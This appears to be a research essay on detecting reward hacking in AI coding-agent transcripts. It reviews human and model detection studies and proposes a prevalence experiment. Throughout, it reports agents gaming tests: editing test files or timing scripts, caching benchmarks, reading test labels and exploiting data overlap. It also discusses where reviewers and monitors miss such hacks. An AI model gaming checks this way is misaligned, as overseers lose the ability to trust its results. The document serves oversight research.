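METR's MALT dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. Of these, 103 (0.9%) contain unprompted reward hacks, but METR warns against using the frequency of its labels as a base rate. Its staff searched for hacks using unusual scores, keywords and automated classifiers, and people reviewed only some of the transcripts. METR also added 1,505 runs in which it had told the model to misbehave or edited the transcript afterwards.

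METR presumes that 8,229 unreviewed transcripts are benign but expects about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. Some of the mislabelled transcripts may contain other behaviours that METR labels, such as giving up early, but 490 is nearly five times the number of confirmed natural hacks. Because hacks are rare, even a small error rate among unreviewed transcripts could mean that more hacks were missed than confirmed.

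### How well people have done

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on human readers. It introduces TRACE, a set of 517 transcripts built to test automated detectors. A language model wrote the transcripts as conversations between a user and a coding agent. They average about 26 turns, and 249 are benign. Three software engineers independently judged whether each transcript contained a hack and, if so, what kind.

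The engineers' agreement on whether there was a hack had a Cohen's kappa of 0.776, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, they rated the difficulty of detection, based on the time it took, at 2.5 out of 5. Deshpande and colleagues plot human scores next to the models' and describe human performance as strong, but they give no figure for it in the text.

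These scores probably overstate how well people detect hacks. Human annotations also supplied the correct answers, so a hack the engineers missed could be labeled benign. The engineers rejected about 19% of the transcripts they reviewed, and did so more often for subjective kinds of hack. The final set excludes the rejected transcripts, but real reviewers can't discard cases they find unconvincing.

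HackTrace offers a cleaner test, although it used only one annotator. The annotator, who was not an author and did not know the existing labels, judged 305 transcripts, using a language model to help interpret the code. The annotator's judgments matched the labels on 97.0% of the transcripts. If the labels are correct, the annotator missed 7 of 165 hacks and wrongly flagged 2 of 140 clean transcripts.

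Even those seven misses may not be oversights. Five were edits to a test file that the annotator did not consider shortcuts, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that the original label was wrong in the other two. The two apparent false alarms were borderline cases. With a model's help, then, a careful person can recognise nearly all the hacks in very short transcripts. Each transcript had at most three turns and 600 new tokens (a few hundred words).

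MALT provides less evidence about human accuracy, despite its scale. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 transcripts, but the expected 6% error rate applies to the transcripts they did not review. Human judgment also determined the labels for natural behaviour, so those labels can't be used to measure how often the reviewers were wrong.

Agreement can be much lower when ordinary readers judge longer material. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion, 247 online annotators rated 300 transcripts of agents interacting. Each transcript took 10 to 40 minutes. Pairs of annotators who read the same transcript gave the same answer to 68% of the yes-or-no questions in the first part, for a kappa of only 0.27. The annotators were not engineers looking for hacks, so trained reviewers would probably agree more often. Still, their reading times are closer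 to a working reviewer's than a quick look at three turns of code would be.

### Samples with too many hacks

None of the human studies of reward hacks used a realistic rate of hacks. The target behaviour was present in 52% of the final TRACE set, 54% of the HackTrace sample and 62% of the transcripts that people reviewed for MALT. Samples like these are enriched, meaning they contain far more targets than ordinary work does. Enrichment is useful because, at the Accio Team's rate, a random sample of 305 transcripts would have about a 75% chance of containing no hacks.

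Accuracy on a sample enriched with hacks may not hold where hacks are rarer. The HackTrace annotator's hit and false-alarm rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.9, which is very good. If this annotator kept the same d′ but adopted the best criterion for a prevalence of 1%, weighting misses and false alarms equally, they would miss about 22% of hacks instead of 4%. At a prevalence of 0.09%, they would miss about 43%. The share of all transcripts they judged correctly would still rise, reaching 99.7% at 1% prevalence, so overall accuracy would not reveal the extra misses.

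This calculation assumes that only the criterion changes. Annotators know they are looking for hacks and encounter one every few minutes. A reviewer who hasn't seen a hack for months might read less carefully, which would lower d′ too. The difference between radiologists' performance in the laboratory and in the clinic suggests that both changes are possible, though that difference had other possible explanations.

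False-alarm rates may not apply to ordinary work either, because Jiang and colleagues sampled each category separately. Both of the annotator's false alarms came from a group of 25 honest but incorrect solutions, a rate of 8%. If ordinary work consisted mainly of such solutions, the annotator would wrongly flag about 800 of every 10,000 transcripts. At a prevalence of 0.09%, only about nine of those 10,000 would contain hacks.

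Even kappa depends on prevalence. Suppose two reviewers each independently misjudge 5% of hacked transcripts and 5% of clean ones. They agree on 90.5% of transcripts at any prevalence, but their kappa is 0.81 when half of the transcripts contain hacks and 0.14 when 1% do, because two people who rarely flag anything would agree most of the time by chance. The second part of *Inter-Agent Influence* similarly reports 76% agreement between annotators but a kappa of 0.14. A low kappa in the field would therefore not show that reviewers had become worse, and TRACE's kappa of 0.776 doesn't predict what kappa would be there.

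An automated monitor could make reviewing transcripts in the field more like reviewing an enriched sample, since reviewers would read only what it flagged. METR found that the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the target behaviours in MALT while wrongly flagging 5% of benign transcripts. With a catch rate of 85%, about a quarter of the flagged transcripts would contain hacks if the original prevalence were 2%, but only about 1.5% would if it were 0.09%. Reviewers could therefore still be looking for something rare. The monitors may also do worse on real hacks, because many of the prompted examples in MALT are obvious.

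### When more clean transcripts helped the models

In language models, Deshpande and colleagues found what looks like the opposite of a low-prevalence effect. They gave each model transcripts one at a time or in groups of five or ten, and varied the share of benign transcripts in a group. Every model performed better as this share rose from 25% to 90%. Models also did better when they judged transcripts in groups rather than singly. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% with single transcripts and 63% with groups.

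The detection rate is an F1 score, although the paper sometimes describes it as the share of hacks detected. An F1 score combines the share of hacks that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The version used here also calculates a score for recognising benign transcripts and averages the two. With TRACE's mix of transcripts, a detector could score 63% by missing 65% of hacks and raising no false alarms, or by missing 37% of hacks and wrongly flagging 37% of benign transcripts. The score alone therefore can't distinguish a strict detector from a less accurate one that flags transcripts more readily.

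Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have been very strict about what it flagged as a hack. When it judged transcripts one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it saw ten transcripts together. Comparing transcripts may have made it more willing to flag, better at recognising hacks, or both.

The result for the benign share uses another measure, the match rate, which shows how well a detector identified the kind of hack among only the hacks it had found. The match rate could rise even if the detector missed more hacks, so it can't test for a low-prevalence effect.

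The model's instructions to look for outliers also favoured groups with few hacks. In a group of ten with nine benign transcripts, the hack is the outlier, but when only a quarter are benign, the honest transcripts stand out instead. This could explain some of the improvement even if rarity has no general benefit.

Human reviewers usually read transcripts one after another, and over an afternoon they may tire or come to expect clean transcripts. Neither can happen to a model that receives a whole group at once, with no memory of earlier groups. Even the lowest prevalence in the experiment, 10%, is well above the rates in real coding sessions. People might also benefit from seeing several transcripts side by side, but the models' results don't establish that.

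Other tests of models suggest that performance on one collection poorly predicts performance on another. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines material from eleven datasets, with similar numbers of hacked and clean examples for most kinds of behaviour. The best model was more than 93% accurate overall. But on MALT and TRACE, which contain transcripts of agents using tools over many turns, the four strongest models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other sources. Their hit rates fell by about 25 to 28 points, so most of the extra errors were probably misses. Quan and colleagues caution that the sources differ in length, task and type of hack, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

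### How a transcript differs from an image

The most obvious difference from visual search is length. The median transcript in HackBench has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of the hack. It would take about 12 hours to read at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. A person can skim much of the program output, but someone who spends ten minutes on such a transcript will leave most of it unread. In most visual searches, a few more seconds would be enough to inspect the whole picture. A lower quitting threshold could therefore do more harm in transcript review.

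Finding the one command in 264 is like finding a target in a cluttered picture, which is hard even if every picture contains a target. This differs from low prevalence, where few transcripts contain a hack. All 169 transcripts in HackBench contain hacks, yet the eight models that Li and colleagues tested had trouble finding the commands responsible. The best, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 65%. A study of prevalence would have to keep the clutter the same while changing how many transcripts contain a hack.

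Reviewers may ask a model for help with long transcripts, as the HackTrace annotator did. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) notes that thoroughly reviewing one transcript can require extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance. The reviewer's misses would then depend partly on which passages the model pointed out.

The evidence may also be spread over many steps. A gun in an X-ray image is in one place, but an agent might discover early that the test data overlap with the training data, use the overlap 50 commands later and report the improved score at the end. A reviewer could read each step and still not connect them.

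Some evidence of reward hacking may not be in the transcript. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a language model that could see the task, the transcript and the outcome, but no records of how the agent's actions had affected the grade. The model flagged 35% of the hacks and 62.5% of the legitimate runs. *BenchShield* concludes that the transcript alone doesn't contain enough information. But a judge with no useful information would flag hacked and legitimate runs about equally often. This one flagged legitimate runs more often, so at least some of the transcripts must have been misleading as well as incomplete.

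Unlike an X-ray image, a transcript can also contain arguments that the agent did nothing wrong. Models sometimes missed hacks in TRACE because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, or because the agent had been open about what it was doing. Human reviewers could make the same mistake, especially if they expect honest work. But agents' comments can also help reveal hacks. In six of the seven agents that Prasad and colleagues tested, at least 88% of the clear hacks came with signs that the agent recognised the problem, such as naming the shortcut or questioning the method.

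METR found that monitors detected reward hacks about as well without access to a model's reasoning as with it, probably because an attempted hack also appears in the agent's output. A reviewer short of time may therefore do better to start with the code.

What counts as a reward hack is less settled than what counts as a gun or a tumour. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gives each of 1,300 agent attempts a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Honest work scores about 0, a first suspicious step such as reading a solution file scores about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in the submitted work scores at least 0.85. An agent that reads the solution but then writes its own code falls in between. TRACE's list of hacks includes padding a file with comments, which many engineers would call bad style.

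Written rules don't remove all of this disagreement. In one of the tasks by Prasad and colleagues, the labels were random, so no honest method could predict them, and agents often read the test labels. Both judges had instructions not to count this alone as a hack, but one still flagged 11.7% of the runs and the other 21.0%. Reviewers facing cases like these might also widen their definition of a hack as clear examples become rare, whereas people looking for a T among Ls have little room to redefine their target.

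Finally, a reviewer can often run the code. In Prasad and colleagues' regression tasks, the prediction error of hacked solutions rose by a median of 1.005 on hidden data, compared with 0.012 for the others. The judges had seen these results, so their labels partly reflect them, but the tasks were designed so that the shortcuts could not work on the hidden data. Timing the cached benchmark on a new array for each call would similarly expose the caching.

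If a team ran such a check on every transcript, the result would not depend on whether the reviewer expected a hack. If reviewers ran it only when something looked suspicious, rarity could still make them skip it. The check also has to use inputs that expose the problem, and in the coding experiment, the people who missed silent defects often didn't use such inputs. A bad result doesn't prove that the agent cheated. *Countdown-Code* points out that a solution can pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones without being a hack, so someone still has to read the code and decide whether the agent exploited the test or made an honest mistake.

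## How to test for a prevalence effect in transcript review

Nobody seems to have shown reviewers the same hacked transcripts at different prevalences. Doing so could show whether rarity makes people miss more hacks, and recording how they read could suggest why. The main obstacle is reviewer time, because at low prevalence most of it is spent on transcripts without a hack.

### The same hacks in two queues

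Suppose each reviewer reads 100 transcripts over about a week and decides whether each contains a reward hack. Some reviewers get a queue in which hacks are common, and others get one in which they are rare. The two queues share the same 60 transcripts, in the same positions, and differ only in the other 40.

| Transcripts in the queue | Hacks rare (10%) | Hacks common (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Test hacks, same in both queues | 10 | 10 |
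| Borderline cases, same in both queues | 10 | 10 |
| Clean transcripts, same in both queues | 40 | 40 |
| Other clean transcripts | 40 | 0 |
| Other hacks | 0 | 40 |

The researchers would compare the groups only on the 60 shared transcripts. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, between 8% and 75% of people fixed the silent defect, depending on the task, so even a small difference between the groups' hacks could hide or mimic an effect of rarity. Using the same clean transcripts for both groups also keeps the usual correction for zero false alarms from inflating sensitivity (d′) more in one group than in the other.

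Half of the test hacks would be obvious, like the edited timing script, and half subtle, like the cached benchmark. Ten hacks can't represent every kind, so different reviewers should get different sets of ten, and each set should appear equally often in both queues. The 40 extra hacks should be of the same kinds as the test hacks, because people can miss a rare kind of target even when they often find others. These extra hacks would give the second group more practice, which the researchers could partly offset by showing everyone worked examples of each kind beforehand.

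Half of the reviewers in each prevalence group would learn after every verdict whether it was right, and the other half would get no feedback until the end. Lyu and colleagues crossed prevalence with feedback in this way in a study of blood cells. The two feedback conditions should use different people because the effects of feedback can persist after it stops, so the test needs four groups.

All reviewers should be engineers with similar experience. In *Hip fracture or not*, experts became less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while non-experts became more willing, and d′ didn't change in either group. The evidence that experts and non-experts shifted differently was modest (p = .04). But if something similar happened with transcripts, a mixed group could show no effect on average.

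For each transcript, the software would record the reviewer's verdict, confidence, and reading time, the files and outputs they opened, and any code they ran. Before the experiment starts, the researchers should list the parts of each hacked transcript that together expose the hack, since the final code may not be enough to expose it. On the random-label task in the study by Prasad and colleagues, both judges identified 41 runs as hacks, and in all 41 the evidence came from the course of the run and was not directly visible in the code.

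Eye trackers and heart-rate monitors are probably unnecessary. Dissanayake and colleagues used both, and neither reliably distinguished the defects people resolved from those they didn't. Pauses were more informative. People spent 62% of their time without typing when they resolved a silent defect and 43% when they didn't. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were also useful when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught.

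### What each account predicts

The table shows how results for the rare queue should differ from those for the common queue under four accounts.

| Account | Misses | False alarms | d′ | Time on clean transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion | Rise | Fall | No change | Little change |
| Early quitting | Rise | Fall somewhat, or no change | Falls | Falls |
| Concept widening | Fall, or no change | Rise, mostly on borderline cases | Little change | No clear prediction |
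| Comprehension limit | High in both queues | No change | Low in both queues | No change |

More than one account could be right. Reviewers might both quit early and become stricter about what they flag. They might also catch fewer obvious hacks when hacks are rare, but miss nearly all of the subtle ones in both queues. A comprehension limit alone would not produce a prevalence effect, but it can hide one, so the researchers should analyse obvious and subtle hacks separately.

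Confidence ratings would help to separate a stricter criterion from lower sensitivity. If reviewers rate each transcript on a six-point scale from "certainly clean" to "certainly a hack", researchers can treat each point as a possible cutoff for flagging and plot the resulting hit rates against the false-alarm rates, giving a curve for each group. If rarity only makes people stricter, the two groups' curves should coincide, even though the groups use different cutoffs when they decide between "clean" and "hack".

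The early-quitting account can be made more precise. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies search theory to people who check work drafted by an AI. If there is a defect, the time needed to find it varies randomly around an average of κ minutes, and the chance of still not having found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). A missed defect costs c minutes later on, and repairing one that has been found costs R minutes. If a share q of drafts have a defect, the checking time that minimises total cost is:

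V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Below a prevalence of q†, checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 and R is 10, which makes q† about 0.85%. With those values, the formula gives the following results for a transcript reviewer.

| Prevalence | Best checking time | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 2% |
| 5% | 9 minutes | 17% |
| 1% | 1 minute | 85% |

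A reviewer who quits early when reward hacks are rare may be using their time sensibly. If reviewers quit early for this reason, each tenfold drop in prevalence should shorten their reading of clean transcripts by about the same number of minutes. This pattern wouldn't follow if reviewers only became stricter about what they flag as a hack.

Lijo also tested the model's general prediction on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked business briefs by looking up figures in company filings. Thirty percent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told that only 3% did, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine available lines than when it was told the true rate, and 22.5% of its final briefs contained an error, compared with none. It corrected the error in all 20 cases in which it had looked up a line that exposed one, so its misses came entirely from checking less.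 The prompt stated the costs of checking and of errors, and people may behave differently. But researchers could analyse transcript review in the same way, by measuring how often reviewers opened the parts that expose a hack and how often those who did so recognised it.

If rarity makes reviewers' minds wander, misses, false alarms and reading time on clean transcripts could instead all rise together, as their equivalents did in the visual search experiment by Dewis and colleagues. Total reading time could then be misleading, because a reviewer whose mind wanders with a transcript open can take as long as one who reads it carefully. The researchers could occasionally ask reviewers what they were thinking about, although the question might bring their attention back to the task.

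Testing for concept widening may require another group, because widening is more likely when hacks become rare than when they have always been rare. Hack prevalence for this group could start at 50% and drop to 10% partway through.

### What it would cost

Suppose that reviewers miss 50% of hacks when hacks are common and 70% when they are rare. The standard formula for the number of hacked transcripts that each group must judge is:

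n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With miss rates of 50% and 70%, n is about 93. The clean transcripts add most of the work.

| Prevalence | Transcripts needed to include 93 hacks | Reading time at ten minutes each |
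|---|---|---|
| 50% | 186 | 31 hours |
| 10% | 930 | 155 hours |
| 5% | 1,860 | 310 hours |
| 1% | 9,300 | 1,550 hours |

These figures assume that judgments are independent, but lenient reviewers will tend to miss more hacks than suspicious ones, so one reviewer's judgments will tend to be correlated. If each reviewer judges m hacks and any two of those judgments have correlation ρ, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten hacks per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs 177 judgments, or 18 reviewers.

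In the two-queue design, those 18 people would each read for about 17 hours, for a total of 300 hours per group and 1,200 hours across all four groups. This would be enough to detect a 20-point effect of rarity both with feedback and without it, analyzed separately. Showing that feedback changes the effect by 20 points would take about twice as many judgments per group as this design provides, and showing a 10-point change would take about eight times as many.

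### Ways to reduce the cost

Pooling reviewers makes it feasible to test very low prevalence, though it doesn't reduce the total reading time. At 1% prevalence, 93 people could each read 100 transcripts, only one of which contains a hack. This avoids repeated judgments of hacks by the same person, but it makes it impossible to estimate any one reviewer's sensitivity, since each would score either 0% or 100%.

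A hierarchical model can combine such sparse data to estimate the effect of prevalence, while allowing for differences in how readily reviewers flag transcripts and how difficult each transcript is. Reviewers with little data still contribute to the overall estimate, but the model pulls their individual estimates toward the group average. Dewis and colleagues used models of this kind and chose their sample size by running simulations based on a pilot experiment, which is safer than guessing a value for ρ as above.

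Ignoring the differences between reviewers would make the results look too certain. Lijo simulated studies of working time in which 16 people each did 15 tasks. When the calculation treated the tasks as independent, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. Resampling people, keeping each person's tasks together, raised this to 91%, and a method designed for small samples of people reached 95%.

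Testing at a moderately low prevalence saves the most time. To include the same number of hacks, a test at 10% prevalence requires a tenth as much reading as one at 1%, and 10% is low enough to produce a clear effect in visual search. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets at 50% prevalence and 40% at 10%. Based on the trend Caruso and colleagues found across studies, the criterion shift should be about half a standard deviation smaller at 10% than at 1%, compared with an average shift of 1.80. But a test at 10% wouldn't show how many hacks people miss at 0.1%, and few visual search studies have tested prevalences below 1%.

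Short transcripts would also save time, but they could remove part of the effect, because reviewers have little to gain by stopping early when a transcript takes one minute to read. An experiment on short transcripts could test whether reviewers adopt a stricter criterion when hacks are rare, but even if it found no effect, reviewers might still quit early on long ones.

### Changing the feedback without changing the work

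Methods that reduce the prevalence effect can also help explain it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were abnormal. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on those. The other two thirds represented the real work. Of these, 20% showed abnormal cells, and participants received no feedback on them.

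For some participants, 20% of the feedback images were abnormal as well. They missed about 35% to 40% of the abnormal cells in the real work and wrongly flagged about 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. The others, who saw feedback images that were half abnormal, missed fewer abnormal cells and flagged more healthy ones, so their two error rates were much closer together. Changing the feedback images therefore changed how people judged the real ones, even though abnormal cells were equally rare in the real work for both groups.

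However, the feedback images also changed the overall prevalence. Participants couldn't tell which images would give feedback until they had answered, and 20% of all the cells they saw were abnormal in one condition and 30% in the other. The prizes depended only on the feedback images, so when half of those were abnormal, a looser criterion gave participants a better chance of winning. The shift may therefore have come from the feedback, the extra abnormal cells or the prizes.

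A transcript experiment could separate these explanations by adding the same known hacks to two queues, giving feedback on them in only one, and paying reviewers equally in both. If the known hacks helped even without feedback, seeing more hacks would be enough to produce the benefit. If they helped only with feedback, reviewers would need to learn something from the answers.

### Probe trials

Becker and colleagues made this comparison for visual search. People looked for rare letters, and the researchers mixed in probe trials, which were extra displays that always contained a target. In the experiment that compared feedback with no feedback, 81 people found 68.7% of the real targets without probes and 74.4% with them. The gain did not differ reliably between those who received feedback on the probes and those who didn't, so most of it seems to have come from the extra targets themselves.

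The probes mainly helped people find targets like the probes. In another experiment, people searched for a T or an O. When every probe contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. If they had become more careful or expected more targets of any kind, they should have found more of both.

Researchers could add transcripts with edited timing scripts to the review queue as probes, then measure whether reviewers also catch more cached benchmarks. If they don't, the probes have taught them to look for a particular sign. If they do, and they also spend longer reading clean transcripts, the probes have probably made them search for longer before giving up. If they catch more but also flag more clean transcripts without reading for longer, they have probably lowered their criterion for flagging.

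However, probes may work differently in different tasks. The experiments in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* used extra targets to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%. In the first experiment, the criterion fell, but the evidence for a gain in sensitivity was weak. Observers averaged 22.8 seconds to decide there was no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without the extra targets. Extra targets can therefore also make people search for longer, although only 14 observers took part in these initial searches.

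### Marking the most suspicious step

Another method, called similarity search, has people choose the item most similar to the target on every trial, even when no target is present. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, which showed strong low-prevalence effects with ordinary instructions but no detectable effect with similarity search.

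Airport officers and transcript reviewers have to decide whether an item is a target, not just choose the item most similar to one. When *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect* added that decision, the prevalence effect returned. People watching road videos, for example, located hazards equally well whether they were rare or common, but were less likely to say they would need to respond to them when they were rare. This suggests that rarity can affect people's decision about a target even after they have found it.

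Transcript reviewers could similarly mark the most suspicious step in every transcript and then say whether it was a hack. A reviewer who marks the hack but answers "no" has found the evidence and judged it insufficient. One who marks another step either never reached the evidence or didn't see why it mattered, and the log of opened files would help distinguish these cases. A correct mark is unlikely to be luck in a long transcript, since a random guess among 264 commands would be right less than 0.4% of the time.

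Only some of the reviewers should have to mark a suspicious step, because doing so could change how they read. A reviewer who has to mark a step can't stop after seeing that all tests passed. If this group had a smaller prevalence effect than the other reviewers, early quitting by the others would be a likely reason for the difference.

### When a majority vote fails

Organisations often ask several people to judge the same item and accept the majority's answer. Epping and colleagues show why this can fail for rare targets. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students judged blood cells, knowing the prevalence of abnormal cells but getting no feedback. When 10% of the cells were abnormal, individual students missed 51.1% of the abnormal cells on average, and majority votes among groups of seven missed slightly more.

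Suppose that each person independently catches a target with probability p. A majority of three catches it if all three do, or if exactly two do:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. With an individual miss rate of 51.1%, a majority of three would miss 51.7% of targets and a majority of seven would miss 52.4%. The harm is tiny this close to one half but grows quickly as the individual miss rate rises. If each person missed 70% of targets, a majority of seven would miss 87%.

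This calculation assumes that all targets are equally hard. If reviewers miss 20% of obvious hacks and 80% of subtle ones, a majority vote of seven would miss about 3% of the obvious hacks and 97% of the subtle ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall miss rate would stay at 50%, so the vote would appear to make no difference even though it caught more of the obvious hacks and fewer of the subtle ones.

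Flagging a transcript whenever any reviewer objects would catch more hacks but also raise more false alarms. The number of extra hacks caught depends on whether reviewers miss the same ones. Two people who each miss half of all hacks would both miss only a quarter if their misses were independent, but up to half if they tended to miss the same hacks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes earlier work in which one searcher tended to miss the same targets as another, though Becker and colleagues note that studies of double reading have conflicting results. Several people in each group should therefore judge every test hack, so that the researchers can measure how often reviewers miss the same ones.

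Asking for probabilities can preserve information that is lost in a vote. Some of the DiagnosUs participants estimated how likely each cell was to be abnormal. Epping and colleagues used the feedback images to correct each person's estimates for consistent over- or underestimation. When they counted a cell as abnormal if its corrected estimate was above 50%, individual misses in the 20% feedback condition rose to about 60% and false alarms fell to about 3%. These rates are close to optimal for one person if both errors are equally bad. The original error rates give a d′ of about 1.5, and the best criterion at 20% prevalence would then produce about 58% misses and 5% false alarms.

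With a 50% cut-off, averaging nine of these corrected estimates still missed about 55% of the abnormal cells. That cut-off was too strict, because about three quarters of the cells with an average between 29% and 43% were abnormal. A simple average doesn't account for the fact that several people's weak suspicions can together be strong evidence. After the researchers corrected the averages too, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

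A team of transcript reviewers could do the same if it had enough transcripts with known labels to set the correction. This would help with hacks that several people find slightly suspicious, but would do little for a cached benchmark that everyone mistakes for good engineering.

### Reviewers who guess the purpose

Reviewers who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than they would at work, but this doesn't necessarily remove the difference between the groups. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming people improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the prevalence effect. The observers who searched for longer when extra targets raised prevalence to 44% did so knowing exactly why the researchers had added those targets.

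Volunteers may read every transcript to the end because someone is recording them, and this extra care could still hide a tendency to quit early in ordinary work. A company could check for that tendency by inserting a few known hacks into its reviewers' ordinary queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Reviewers could agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they would happen.

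### Disputed labels

The experiment needs reliable labels for both hacked and clean transcripts. For *OSReward (2026)*, a benchmark for automated judges of computer-use agents, for example, three people independently read each run in full and judged whether the agent had completed the task. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers discussed the case and decided. Labelling and rechecking took about 800 hours, two thirds of the time the four groups in this experiment would spend reading.

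Reviewers may find it harder to agree on hacks, because judging whether a run is a hack depends on how the agent got its result as well as on the result. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents (2026)*, automated judges agreed with people less about an agent's process than about its outcome. Even outcome labels can be wrong. An expert rechecked 30 runs that annotators for an earlier benchmark had labelled successful and rejected eight.

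Labeling errors among the test hacks would affect both groups, so they would mostly make a real effect harder to detect. Suppose a fifth of the "hacks" are really sound work and every reviewer correctly passes them. Miss rates of 50% and 70% would then appear as 60% and 76%, and each group would need 133 judgments instead of 93. If experts still disagree about a case, it belongs among the borderline transcripts, where the researchers would compare how often each group flags them without counting either answer as an error.

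### Planted hacks

Planting hacks lets researchers control how subtle they are, but it can leave clues. In Lijo's experiment, some wrong figures came from another company in the same brief, so the same number appeared twice. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these, compared with 44% to 67% of other kinds of error. A planted hack could also contradict the agent's later comments or produce a speedup that doesn't match the code. For TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues had experienced engineers rate whether an agent could plausibly have behaved as each synthetic transcript showed. Ratings like these would help remove the least realistic cases.

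Researchers can include only natural hacks that somebody has already detected, so the hardest ones to spot are likely to be missing. The experiment should use both planted and natural hacks and report the results separately. If reviewers miss more planted hacks when hacks are rare, but not more natural ones, the effect may come from how the hacks were planted.
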